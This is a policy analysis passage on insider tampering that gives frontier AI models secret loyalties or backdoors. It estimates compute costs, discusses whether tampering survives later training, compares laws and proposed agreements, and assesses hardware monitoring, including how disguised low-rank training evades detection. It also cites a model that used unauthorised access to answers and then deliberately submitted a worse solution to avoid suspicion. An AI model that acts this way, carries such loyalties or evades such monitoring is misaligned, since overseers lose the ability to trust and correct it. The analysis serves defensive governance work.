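All the deliberate changes so far are either narrow, such as a backdoor, or crude, such as general malice. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) treats as an open question whether current methods can build a broad loyalty, in which the model itself decides when and how to act. *Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs* offers slight evidence of movement in that direction. It reports that further training broadened the range of things that Lamerton and Roger's smallest model did for its principal, but the result comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model with one principal, and another AI model did most of the judging.

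A broad loyalty may well take much more compute, because the model would have to apply it in situations unlike anything in its training and hold back when acting would be risky. Lamerton and Roger's models were trained on tens of thousands of examples of a fairly simple rule and still missed about 30% of their opportunities to apply it in tests. If a broad loyalty needed 90 or 100 times as much data as a narrow one, training it into the model with 200 billion active weights would take about 10^22 FLOP, or 6,800 GPU-hours.

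On the other hand, pretraining already gives a frontier model much of the information that an attacker would otherwise have to teach it, including who the prominent governments and executives are, roughly what they want, and how a disloyal employee behaves. Further training might then only have to connect this information to the model's own behavior. Wang and colleagues' finding gives this view some support, since a little narrow training seems to have brought out a broad character that the model could already represent.

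The second argument is convincing about knowledge but less so about reliability. Training a model to be generally malicious is much easier than training one to be scrupulously helpful to everybody except when a particular government would gain. People would also notice a generally malicious model within days of its release, so an attacker benefits little from how little compute it takes to train. On the other hand, Lamerton and Roger's models are small by current standards, and a more capable model might learn a subtle rule from fewer examples.

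The model's ability also limits what training can achieve, which is why Banerjee and Aarne treat sophisticated loyalties as a threat for the near future. That limit may be weakening. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos model. A model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Judging what would arouse suspicion is one of the abilities a broad loyalty needs, and the model showed it without anyone trying to train a loyalty.

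### Whether the change survives later training

An insider's tampering is not much use if the company's ordinary training soon removes it. Frontier developers keep updating their models after release, so even tampering done just before a launch may be followed by more training within weeks. The evidence on whether such changes survive further training is mixed.

Further training can quickly remove the effects of some tampering. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code until it became broadly misaligned, then removed the misalignment completely with 200 harmless examples. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed into the training data. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full post-training that a commercial model goes through.

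Khursheed and colleagues used constitutions to train gpt-oss-20b to favour America and to prefer six cheeses that are more common there over six European ones. The preference for America is the closest thing to a loyalty in this group of experiments. After this training, the model almost always chose an American company over a foreign one, which it had rarely done before. Later RL often eroded the preference for America, even when the researchers kept rewarding the model for following its constitution, but the cheese preference mostly survived.

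Other changes are more durable. Lamerton and Roger cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through safety training, and training against the bad behaviour could hide it instead of removing it. Khursheed and colleagues list more recent cases in which good behaviour lasted. For example, training a model not to scheme lost only a little of its effect after capability training. They suggest that these traits may persist because the later training does not reward the opposite behaviour.

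If this explanation is right, a backdoor would be more likely than a broad loyalty to survive later training. Ordinary training almost never contains the trigger, so nothing in it directly contradicts the hidden behaviour. The misalignment that Wang and colleagues removed showed up in everyday questions, where a few hundred good answers could correct it. A loyalty that affected all of the model's behaviour would likewise be exposed to the developer's later training. The explanation is incomplete, however, because the preference for America also faded in runs that did not reward the model for breaking its rules.

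A capable model might protect a loyalty by behaving perfectly whenever it believed it was in training. But the attacker would have to instil this behaviour too, and it would have to keep working while the company changed the model for unrelated reasons.

An attacker could instead repeat the job after each update. Running the 200-billion example every week for a year would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the lowest threshold in the table. That much compute is manageable, but each repetition gives colleagues another chance to notice.

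### Trial runs and automated help

The estimates so far cover one successful run, but an attacker would almost certainly need more than one attempt. They would have to try different data and settings, test the results, and check that the model still did its normal work. Compute for a hundred full-size attempts is probably more than enough, particularly as an attacker could do much of this testing on smaller models.

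A hundred runs take 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1,100 GPU-hours, for the 32-billion model, and about 10^22 FLOP, or 6,800 GPU-hours, for the model with 200 billion active weights. The larger total reaches the lowest threshold in the table, but is a tenth of 10^23, a thousandth of 10^25 and a ten-thousandth of 10^26. Because each run produces a separate model, a rule that counts compute separately for each model might never add the runs together.

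Compute accounting does only slightly better. On a cluster of 10,000 chips over 90 days, a hundred tampering runs would use about 280 of the 900,000 chip-days, or 0.03%. To rule them out, a verifier would have to confirm how more than 99.97% of the cluster's capacity was used.

If a broad loyalty needs both a hundred times more data and a hundred full-size trials, the total rises to about 10^24 FLOP, or 28,000 chip-days. This is still a tenth of the 10^25 threshold, but it is 3% of the cluster's capacity, and a verifier who could confirm 97% of the work would have a realistic chance of noticing the gap. The usefulness of accounting therefore depends heavily on how much data and how many trials a broad loyalty needs, which no one has yet established.

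For now, lack of skill probably limits tampering more than lack of compute does, but AI systems are likely to make skill less of a constraint. Khursheed and colleagues say they used AI assistants to write their training and evaluation code and to run and monitor the experiments. An insider with access to a good automated researcher might not need to know much about training.

Such help also uses compute. An automated researcher with 200 billion active weights that processed a billion tokens during the project would use about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, four times as much as the fine-tuning example. But this would be inference, which the existing thresholds do not count, and inside an AI company it would resemble other employees' use of AI assistants. The insider would have to tell the assistant what to do, though, and the company may keep a record of those instructions.

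### Training for capability is far larger

Post-training as a whole is no longer small. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. It expected reasoning training could soon account for most of the compute used to train a frontier model. Højmark and colleagues wrote in 2026 that frontier companies were still massively scaling up reinforcement learning.

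According to Epoch AI, 8,000 steps of RL raised the score of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, from 10% to 71% on a demanding mathematics competition. This used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the underlying model. Khursheed and colleagues needed 60 steps to install their backdoor, though steps vary in size, so the comparison is rough. In terms of compute, a fifth of a 10^25 FLOP pretraining run is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 20,000 times the estimate for making a model with 200 billion active weights narrowly loyal.

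The gap makes sense because capability training has to teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, whereas tampering mostly redirects abilities it already has. The gap also limits what regulators would gain by counting post-training compute. They would measure a model's capability better, but a tampering job would be an even smaller fraction of the new total than of the old one. A company that runs RL on this scale also has good reason to run many small tests, and a 68 GPU-hour job would look much like any of them.

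## What laws and proposed agreements count

Several laws and proposals already count some post-training compute, but none of them requires a developer to report a tampering run because of how much compute it uses. Nearly all of them would cover a leading developer's model. Other duties determine whether anyone outside the company learns about a small change to that model, and the developer often decides for itself how those duties apply.

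To compare them, suppose a company trained a frontier model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and someone there later tampers with it in a run of 10^20 FLOP, the same amount of compute as in the earlier example with 200 billion active weights. The run increases the model's total training compute by one part in three million.

### The European Union's AI Act

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market (the provider) must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

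Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes cumulative compute as covering activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and lists fine-tuning among them. A tampering run does not aim to enhance capabilities and might take place after deployment, so it would not count on a literal reading. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended a broader rule that counts all computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's weights, unless a specific exclusion applies. The tampering run would probably count under that rule, but it would not visibly change the reported total. Providers report their compute to two significant figures, so it would take 100,000 such runs to move the example model from 3.0 × 10^26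 to 3.1 × 10^26.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the Act, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes anything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) likewise concludes from the guidelines that a provider's own fine-tuning never creates a new model. A tampering run therefore never requires a new notification.

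Treating everything as one model also has an advantage, because the provider's duties continue after release. It must update its technical documentation, continuously assess systemic risks and maintain the model's cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle. A secret loyalty in a widely used model could plausibly count as a systemic risk, since the definition includes foreseeable harm to public security and society as a whole. A provider that knew about the tampering would arguably have to address it. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives the technical documentation only on request, and it would need some reason to ask about one fine-tuning run among many.

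Under a separate rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, and the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission expects a modification this large to change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly. For the example model, the limit is 10^26 FLOP, as much compute as a million tampering runs. The Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning will fall below the limit.

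A rogue employee does not clearly fit either category, because they use the provider's weights and computers but are hardly acting on its behalf. The guidelines leave such questions to case-by-case assessment and suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. The provider therefore probably stays responsible, which seems right, but it can only report changes it knows about.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists changes including later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on "nudifier" apps, but no change to the 10^25 threshold or to the treatment of later modifications. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, the amendment did not roll back any rules already in force, including the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The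 Commission has been able to enforce those duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

The Commission can change the threshold separately, and most of the political pressure has been to raise it. France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A moderate increase would not affect the example model, which is 30 times over the current threshold.

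### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. The tampering run would count if it were a material modification, but the example model had already passed the threshold before that run started.

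Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". "Unreleased" presumably means unpublished, which would include the weights of a model that a company serves to customers from its own computers. This requirement comes closer to describing insider tampering than any other rule considered here.

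The developer has to describe and follow its security practices, but it doesn't have to report each change to the weights. Information about a particular run could reach the state or the public in a few ways:

- Before deploying a "substantially modified" version of a model, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report. Large developers set out in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough. A narrow loyalty that barely affects ordinary output would probably not qualify.
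- Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. An unauthorised modification of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.
- Large developers must regularly send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Somebody at the company would have to know about the tampering and include it.
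- Certain employees can report violations to the state Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against them.

The whistleblower route looks the most promising because it doesn't depend on the company's management. SB 53's new protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed a strange training job might not be one of them, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply. Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must share these reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, but can withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it.

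The law's definition of catastrophic risk is another obstacle. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A model waiting to help its principal with a cyberattack might meet this definition, but one that quietly slants its advice towards a politician for years would be well outside it.

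Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Like California's law, it uses a figure of 10^26 operations, and the tampering run is negligible against that figure. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* described RAISE's liability standard, while RAISE was still a bill, as narrower than California's, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. It would be hard to show in advance that harm was the probable consequence of a model's loyalty, since the model might never have an opportunity to act on it.

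### When the leadership orders the change

SB 53 does not define "unauthorized". A change to the weights is plainly unauthorised if an engineer causes it by slipping bad examples into a dataset without permission. If the chief executive orders the same change, whether it is unauthorised depends on who has the power to authorise it, which the company largely decides in its own rules.

If a framework lets senior management approve changes to the weights, a chief executive could approve a secret job and still comply, at least on paper. If it instead requires approval from several named people and a record that the board can inspect, an executive who bypasses these requirements has made an unauthorised change, whatever their rank. The company would also have broken its own framework, for which the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

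A lawyer might argue that even a chief executive has authority only to act for the company, so a model secretly loyal to the chief executive personally is unauthorised under any framework. That seems reasonable. The argument is much weaker if the loyalty serves the company, for example by making the model favour its maker when advising a government, because the directors might all have approved it.

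The law does give leaders a reason to worry about being caught. It bars a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, and an employee with reasonable cause to suspect a violation can report it to the Attorney General. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The embarrassment of exposure would deter somebody hoping to control a government's AI systems far more than the fine would.

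### Federal reporting and the White House accord

From October 2023 until January 2025, US Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about the development of any model above 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights, and the results of their red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Pistillo and Villalobos pointed out that the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. At the end of 2024 they knew of no model that had exceeded 10^26 operations, so they concluded that no existing model was yet subject to the rule through the compute threshold.

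The duty to report how a company protected its weights could have led to questions about insiders. But a company could have described its security accurately without mentioning, or even knowing about, one unauthorised training job. Red-teaming could have found the loyalty only by chance.

The current federal arrangement is voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

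These commitments apply to companies, so they don't depend on whether a particular run changes a model's legal status. An auditor with access to training records could learn about training jobs that fall below every threshold. But until the standards are published, it is unclear whether auditors will examine changes to weights at all or mainly check that the company has the right policies. If auditors report only to the chief executive, their audits will also offer little protection against tampering by that executive.

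### The agreement proposed by MIRI's Technical Governance Team

The lowest limits come from a proposed international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can do it safely. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted it. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a project for the team's fellowship, summarises its three limits. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require declaration, approval and oversight for runs above 10^22 FLOP. A separate limit would ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

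A separate limit for post-training counts only the new run's compute, rather than adding it to the example model's much larger pretraining total, where it would make little difference. Even so, the tampering run uses a thousandth of the compute allowed by the post-training limit and a hundredth of the level at which a developer would have to declare it.

The limits are set at this level to stop dangerous gains in capability. Ruiloba Portilla asks whether a developer could stay under them and make up the difference with more inference. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed about 1.6 million output tokens, while models trained with around 10^25 needed about 111,000. Returns also diminished as models used more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute still limits what a model can do, so the thresholds remain useful. This is a good argument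 about capability, but it doesn't apply to a model's loyalty.

If training in a broad loyalty took about 10^22 FLOP, as estimated earlier, the run would be roughly at the agreement's threshold for declaration. None of the other instruments comes close to covering a run of that size. An attacker might still stay below the threshold by splitting the work into smaller runs, unless the agreement added up successive runs on the same model.

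### One run under each instrument

| Instrument | Does it cover the company or model? | Must the company report the run? | How might an outsider learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | No separate report, though the documentation must stay up to date | The AI Office requests the documentation, or a serious incident follows |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only if the company considers the model substantially modified, or a reportable incident follows | A whistleblower, or one of the company's reports |
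| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Only if it leads to a reportable safety incident | The incident report |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | It would have | Unclear, as the order did not mention fine-tuning | Red-teaming happens to reveal the loyalty |
| White House accord | Yes, for companies that signed | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | An outside auditor |
| MIRI team's proposed agreement | It covers training runs above its limits | No | Inspectors find the run while looking for larger ones |

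If an insider poisoned the data for a planned run instead, there would be no extra run to report.

This comparison partly supports the filter view. The thresholds select the right developers, and both SB 53 and the EU guidelines go further than the capability tests that Heim and Koessler mainly had in mind. SB 53 addresses modification by insiders, and the EU guidelines extend a provider's duties over a model's whole life. But the filter view also depends on somebody checking what happens inside the selected companies. Under current law, each company does most of that checking itself and decides which changes are significant.

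This may be acceptable if a rogue employee did the tampering, because the company would want to catch them. If the leadership is responsible, the same duties mostly produce documents that the leadership controls. The main exceptions are reports from whistleblowers and outside auditors.

### Counting more of the compute

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. This threshold is meant to separate ordinary fine-tuning from what they call disguised retraining. They also suggest requiring developers to report crossing it. For the example model, 15% is 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough compute for 450,000 tampering runs.

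Pistillo and Villalobos ignore smaller amounts of compute because no regulator could follow every model. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over a million, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Pistillo and Villalobos set their threshold where fine-tuning starts to improve performance detectably. A threshold set where fine-tuning starts to change a model's loyalty would be impractically low. The example run uses about 0.00003% of the original compute, and nobody has shown that this is the minimum.

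*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a much broader count that includes all the compute a developer spends on a project, even on abandoned versions and on "teacher" models whose outputs help to train the final one. It criticises the figure of under $6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, because it left out the cost of the R1 model that V3 learned from. This approach would also count the compute spent on failed tampering attempts and poisoned teacher models.

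An auditor still couldn't detect a small tampering run from the total. Casper and colleagues sensibly allow estimates where exact figures are impractical, but an error of 1% on the example model would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for 30,000 tampering runs. Their proposal for itemised reports that an auditor can check is more useful, because a list could show a small run on its own line, with an explanation that someone at the company would be accountable for.

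To avoid discouraging safety work, one proposed exemption would let developers leave out of the compute count activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. A tampering run would be easy to describe that way. Developers would have to give a rigorous justification that an auditor could examine, but this helps only if the exempt runs still appear in the developer's report and someone reads that report.

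Casper and colleagues also note that two models that differ by a small amount of fine-tuning will often, but not always, behave similarly. Like Epoch AI, they suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of models instead of individual models, partly to avoid repeating the same requirements for near-identical versions.

### Whether lower thresholds would help

Lowering the thresholds that decide which models a law covers would extend its duties to more developers, which might be worthwhile for other reasons. For example, the EU would not presume that a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP poses systemic risk, but such a model could do great harm if it were secretly loyal and a ministry relied on it. The EU already has a lower tier for language models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. It generally treats these as general-purpose models, and their providers have documentation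 duties unless an open-source exemption applies.

Lower thresholds wouldn't reveal anything more about small runs at a company the law already covers, and they would spread regulators' attention over more companies. Erben and colleagues instead recommend aiming compute thresholds at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That narrower focus seems better for catching tampering at leading developers, provided the regulator examines each company more closely.

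Another low threshold would apply to individual training runs, and only at companies already covered. This would spare students and small firms, but large developers would have to report many runs. Suppose a company with 10,000 chips spent 5% of its capacity on small experiments of 68 GPU-hours each, the size of the example run. It would complete about 16,000 of them in 90 days, or more than 170 a day. Reporting each one would waste time, and an inspector would struggle to read all the reports.

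An automatic log would be much cheaper, since large companies already use software to schedule jobs on their chips. The law could also require detailed reports only for runs that contributed to the final weights of a model the company uses or releases. Companies might then report dozens of runs and leave out thousands of abandoned experiments.

With such a log, a whistleblower could point to a missing job, and an auditor could ask to see the data behind a listed one. But the entry for a tampering run might read "fine-tuning, 68 GPU-hours", like thousands of others, and an executive who wanted to hide the run could have it left out. The log would help catch tampering by the company's leaders only if someone outside the company could check it against what the chips did.

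## Whether hardware monitoring can pick out small training jobs

A sensor on a single chip can usually distinguish training from inference within seconds, whether the job lasts an hour or three months. It can therefore detect a small training run that falls below every compute threshold. Detection becomes difficult when a verifier has to monitor a hundred thousand chips at once, many of them running legitimate training jobs.

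### The rhythm of a training step

Training repeats a short cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update, and power draw dips briefly with each update. For three models with 13 to 21 billion weights, Gargiulo and Kulp list cycles of just over a second.

This pattern is slow by electronic standards. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current about ten million times a second, but cutting the rate 256-fold lowered their classifier's accuracy only from 97% to 95%. So a verifier could probably use much cheaper sensors.

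Part of inference resembles training, even though inference has no backward pass or update. During prefill, when the model reads a prompt, the chip processes many tokens together and does a lot of arithmetic, as it does in the forward pass of training. During decode, when the model writes its answer one token at a time, memory speed is the main limit. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 inference and other non-training set-ups on an H100 and found that 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic typical of training. To identify training, a classifier therefore has to follow the chip's activity over several seconds rather than rely on a snapshot.

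When several chips train a model together, they have to exchange results at every step. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports the power draw of H100 servers, recorded ten times a second while they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA. After about three minutes of loading, the power swung rapidly as the chips alternated between computing and moving data. The swings became more pronounced as the number of chips rose from 8 to 64. The eight-chip job took about 86 minutes.

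A single chip doesn't exchange results with other chips, so a slow power meter has much less signal to detect. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training rhythm changed the power draw of one A100 by only a few watts, out of about 370 watts.

LoRA shortens the dip, but most of the cycle remains. Gargiulo and Kulp's data included 170 recordings of ordinary LoRA training, and a classifier trained only on ordinary work recognised 94–100% of ordinary training, including LoRA. LoRA alone therefore does little to prevent detection.

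### Tests on single chips and servers

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of a GPU's own readings once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as rendering video and mining cryptocurrency. They trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote on the answer.

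The classifier was right 98.2% of the time when given 30 seconds of readings from a run outside its training data. It correctly identified 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else as training. It was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings.

Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight GPUs at once. They list this as a limitation because frontier training uses thousands, but eight is about the right number for tampering. Their data include 152 runs that split a model of 7 to 70 billion weights across several chips, which is close to what an insider fine-tuning a mid-sized model would do. When they tried to conceal training on several chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, even when its training data did not include that method of concealment.

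Gargiulo and Kulp used their external probe on one H200 to make 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and of 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

Both of those classifiers learned from examples of training, whereas Kimpson's monitor learned only from declared inference and idle time on one H200. Of the 23.4 hours of recordings, Kimpson reserved those from one day for testing. The test recordings contained 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes, hidden among the declared inference. The monitor found all 188, typically within three seconds. Making a 32-billion-parameter model loyal to a politician would take one chip about 11 hours by the earlier estimate,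 so a monitor like this would have thousands of chances to detect the training.

These results are less reassuring when an operator is trying to hide the training. Disguised low-rank training was the hardest case to detect. Detection was as low as 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's study, but in Gargiulo and Kulp's study, adding a test for the weight update itself restored detection to at least 98%. Kimpson did not test this case.

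Disguising a training run also reduced its speed by 28–69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning in the examples that Gargiulo and Kulp timed. Rahman and Tajdari argue that slowdowns of this kind make hiding unviable at frontier scale, which is probably right, since a three-month run could take nine months or more. The slowdown is one of the main reasons for confidence in monitoring large runs, but it would hardly hinder a small one. The 68 GPU-hour tampering job from the earlier example would grow to only about 220 GPU-hours, which eight chips could finish in a little over a day.

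### One meter for a whole data centre

A single meter on the building's power supply would avoid the need for a sensor on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls at the same rhythm. The rhythm drifts when some chips slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues adapted a passive sonar method that tracks a tone as its frequency changes. In their simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, taken only twice a second, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

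However, the simulation did not test whether monitoring can pick out small jobs. In each simulated data centre, one main workload accounted for 90% of the peak power that the AI work drew. Four smaller training runs shared 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs shared the remaining 5%. Kimpson and colleagues compared data centres whose main workload was training with data centres whose main workload was inference. The eight smaller jobs were present in both.

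A data centre with four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs therefore counted as innocent, as long as its main workload was inference. The researchers set the threshold so that the method would raise no alarm in 99% of such cases. The 96% figure doesn't measure whether the meter could find a fine-tuning job, because the method had to ignore fine-tuning.

Even these background jobs were large compared with a tampering run. Each simulated fine-tuning job used 1.25% of the peak power, equivalent to about 125 chips in a cluster of 10,000. An eight-chip job would use 0.08%. Measuring total energy use over a longer period would not help much either, since Kimpson and colleagues found in separate work that it only loosely limits how much computation could be hidden. A facility meter could be very useful for detecting secret pretraining, but finding a small tampering run would require sensors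 on individual chips or servers.

### What the detection rates depend on

Each of these results rests on conditions that a real inspection might not meet:

| Study | Scale of the test | What the result assumes | Main gaps for small tampering runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine NVIDIA GPU types, up to eight chips at a time | Nobody can forge the chip's own readings | Reinforcement learning, and servers answering many users at once |
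| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200, models of 4–21 billion weights | The verifier controls the probe and has examples of similar work | Other chips, several chips at once, and inference that writes answers |
| Kimpson | One H200, a model of 168 million weights | The verifier has honest recordings of every kind of declared work | Large models, varied demand from users, and disguised low-rank training |
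| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centres | Real power draw resembles the simulation, and nobody tampers with the meter | Small jobs, which the study treats as background |

The first assumption is currently false when the operator controls the machine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident or otherwise trustworthy way to monitor their use. An external probe avoids this problem, but someone has to fit one to each monitored chip and prevent interference with it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that this would probably require continuous on-site monitoring.

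Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier without data from one GPU type, then tested it on that type. Its accuracy stayed above 99% on undisguised workloads. They tested only NVIDIA chips, though, and big developers also use others, such as Google's TPUs.

Unfamiliar work was a bigger problem. Kimpson built two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and tested them on new recordings from the same model of chip. The first, trained only on recordings of ordinary work, completely missed one of three hidden training runs. The second, which was also trained on recordings of disguised training, caught all three but labelled every recording of declared prefill as training, so a verifier relying on it would have received constant alarms from chips that were only processing prompts. The verifier could not have told from either classifier which mistake to expect.

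Kimpson's own monitor avoids this by learning from recordings of the operator's actual work, so it depends heavily on their quality. The recordings need to cover several days. In a rough check, a monitor whose reference came from a few minutes of inference on one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. The recordings also need to be free of training, because even a little can corrupt them. In one test, training made up only 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, and the monitor completely missed the hardest of the hidden runs, without any warning sign.

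Kimpson recommends that verifiers watch the recordings being made and later test the monitor with training that should trigger it. This training should closely resemble the declared work, because a monitor can pass an easy test and still miss something subtler. This seems feasible for a few kinds of work on a few chips. It would be much harder at a company that serves dozens of models and changes its software every week, and Kimpson did not test how the effort grows with scale.

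None of these studies included reinforcement learning (RL), and that gap also matters for tampering. RL's weight updates should still leave a trace between the stretches of text generation, but nobody has yet measured how well these methods would detect it.

### False alarms across many chips

Kimpson's monitor raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one chip, but if the rate held across 100,000 chips, it would produce

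100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour,

or about three every second.

The true rate could be very different, because one alarm is almost no evidence of how often alarms happen. That alarm also came during idle time, which made up nearly all of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms during declared inference, but the test included less than half an hour of it. That result is consistent with a rate close to zero, but Kimpson calculates that it is also consistent with up to about six alarms an hour on each chip, or 630,000 an hour across 100,000 chips.

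Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would do no better without further filtering. It wrongly flagged 3.1% of the 30-second windows that contained no training. At 120 separate windows an hour, a chip that never trained would set off nearly four false alarms every hour. A verifier could raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more training.

To limit false alarms to one a day across 100,000 chips, a monitor would have to average 2.4 million chip-hours between them, about 270,000 times longer than 8.8 hours. Plausible improvements to a classifier that judges a few seconds at a time are unlikely to achieve this.

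A verifier can observe chips for longer than a few seconds before judging, because the tampering jobs in the earlier examples last for hours. The larger ones also occupy all eight chips in a server. If false alarms occurred independently at Kimpson's rate, eight chips in the same server would practically never all raise one in the same minute. A verifier could ignore any alarm that did not persist for ten minutes on several neighbouring chips and still have more than eight hours to catch a nine-hour job.

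In the facility simulation, combining evidence over time greatly reduced false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate for every five-minute window, an innocent data centre would set off about three alarms a day. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows into one running test, 3 of 2,000 innocent data centres set off an alarm in a whole day. If a monitor on each chip could match that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 150 false alarms a day. Inspectors could probably handle that many, especially if the company's job records quickly explained most of them.

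But in practice, false alarms would not be independent. If a company released a new model or changed its serving software, thousands of chips might start producing unfamiliar patterns at the same moment and continue for days. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all the prefill work. These alarms are at least easy to investigate, since the company can declare the new work and the verifier can record it. However, inspectors might get used to accepting such explanations, which would make it easier for a company to pass off a false one.

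Small jobs on a single chip are the hardest to tell apart from false alarms, because a verifier cannot check whether neighbouring chips raise the same alarm. The verifier can still wait to see whether the alarm persists, but a simple backdoor in a small model might take only minutes to train. False alarms therefore look like a serious problem for catching tampering that takes minutes on one chip, though a manageable one when the tampering takes hours on several chips.

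### Detecting training and detecting unauthorised training

Even a monitor with no false alarms would pick up all of a developer's legitimate training, and there is a great deal of it.

Most jobs on clusters used to develop language models are small. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) studied an 800-GPU cluster during a project to build Japanese medical models. About 77% of the jobs ran on a single eight-GPU server, but these jobs used less than 2% of the GPU time. On two clusters in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), pretraining made up 0.9% and 3.2% of jobs.

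Many of these small jobs involve no training. On both clusters in the 2024 study, most jobs evaluated models, and Konishi and colleagues mention dataset preparation as another common task. A good classifier could exclude these jobs, but legitimate fine-tuning can be just as short. In a standard benchmark, Konishi and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA on one eight-GPU server in 28 minutes.

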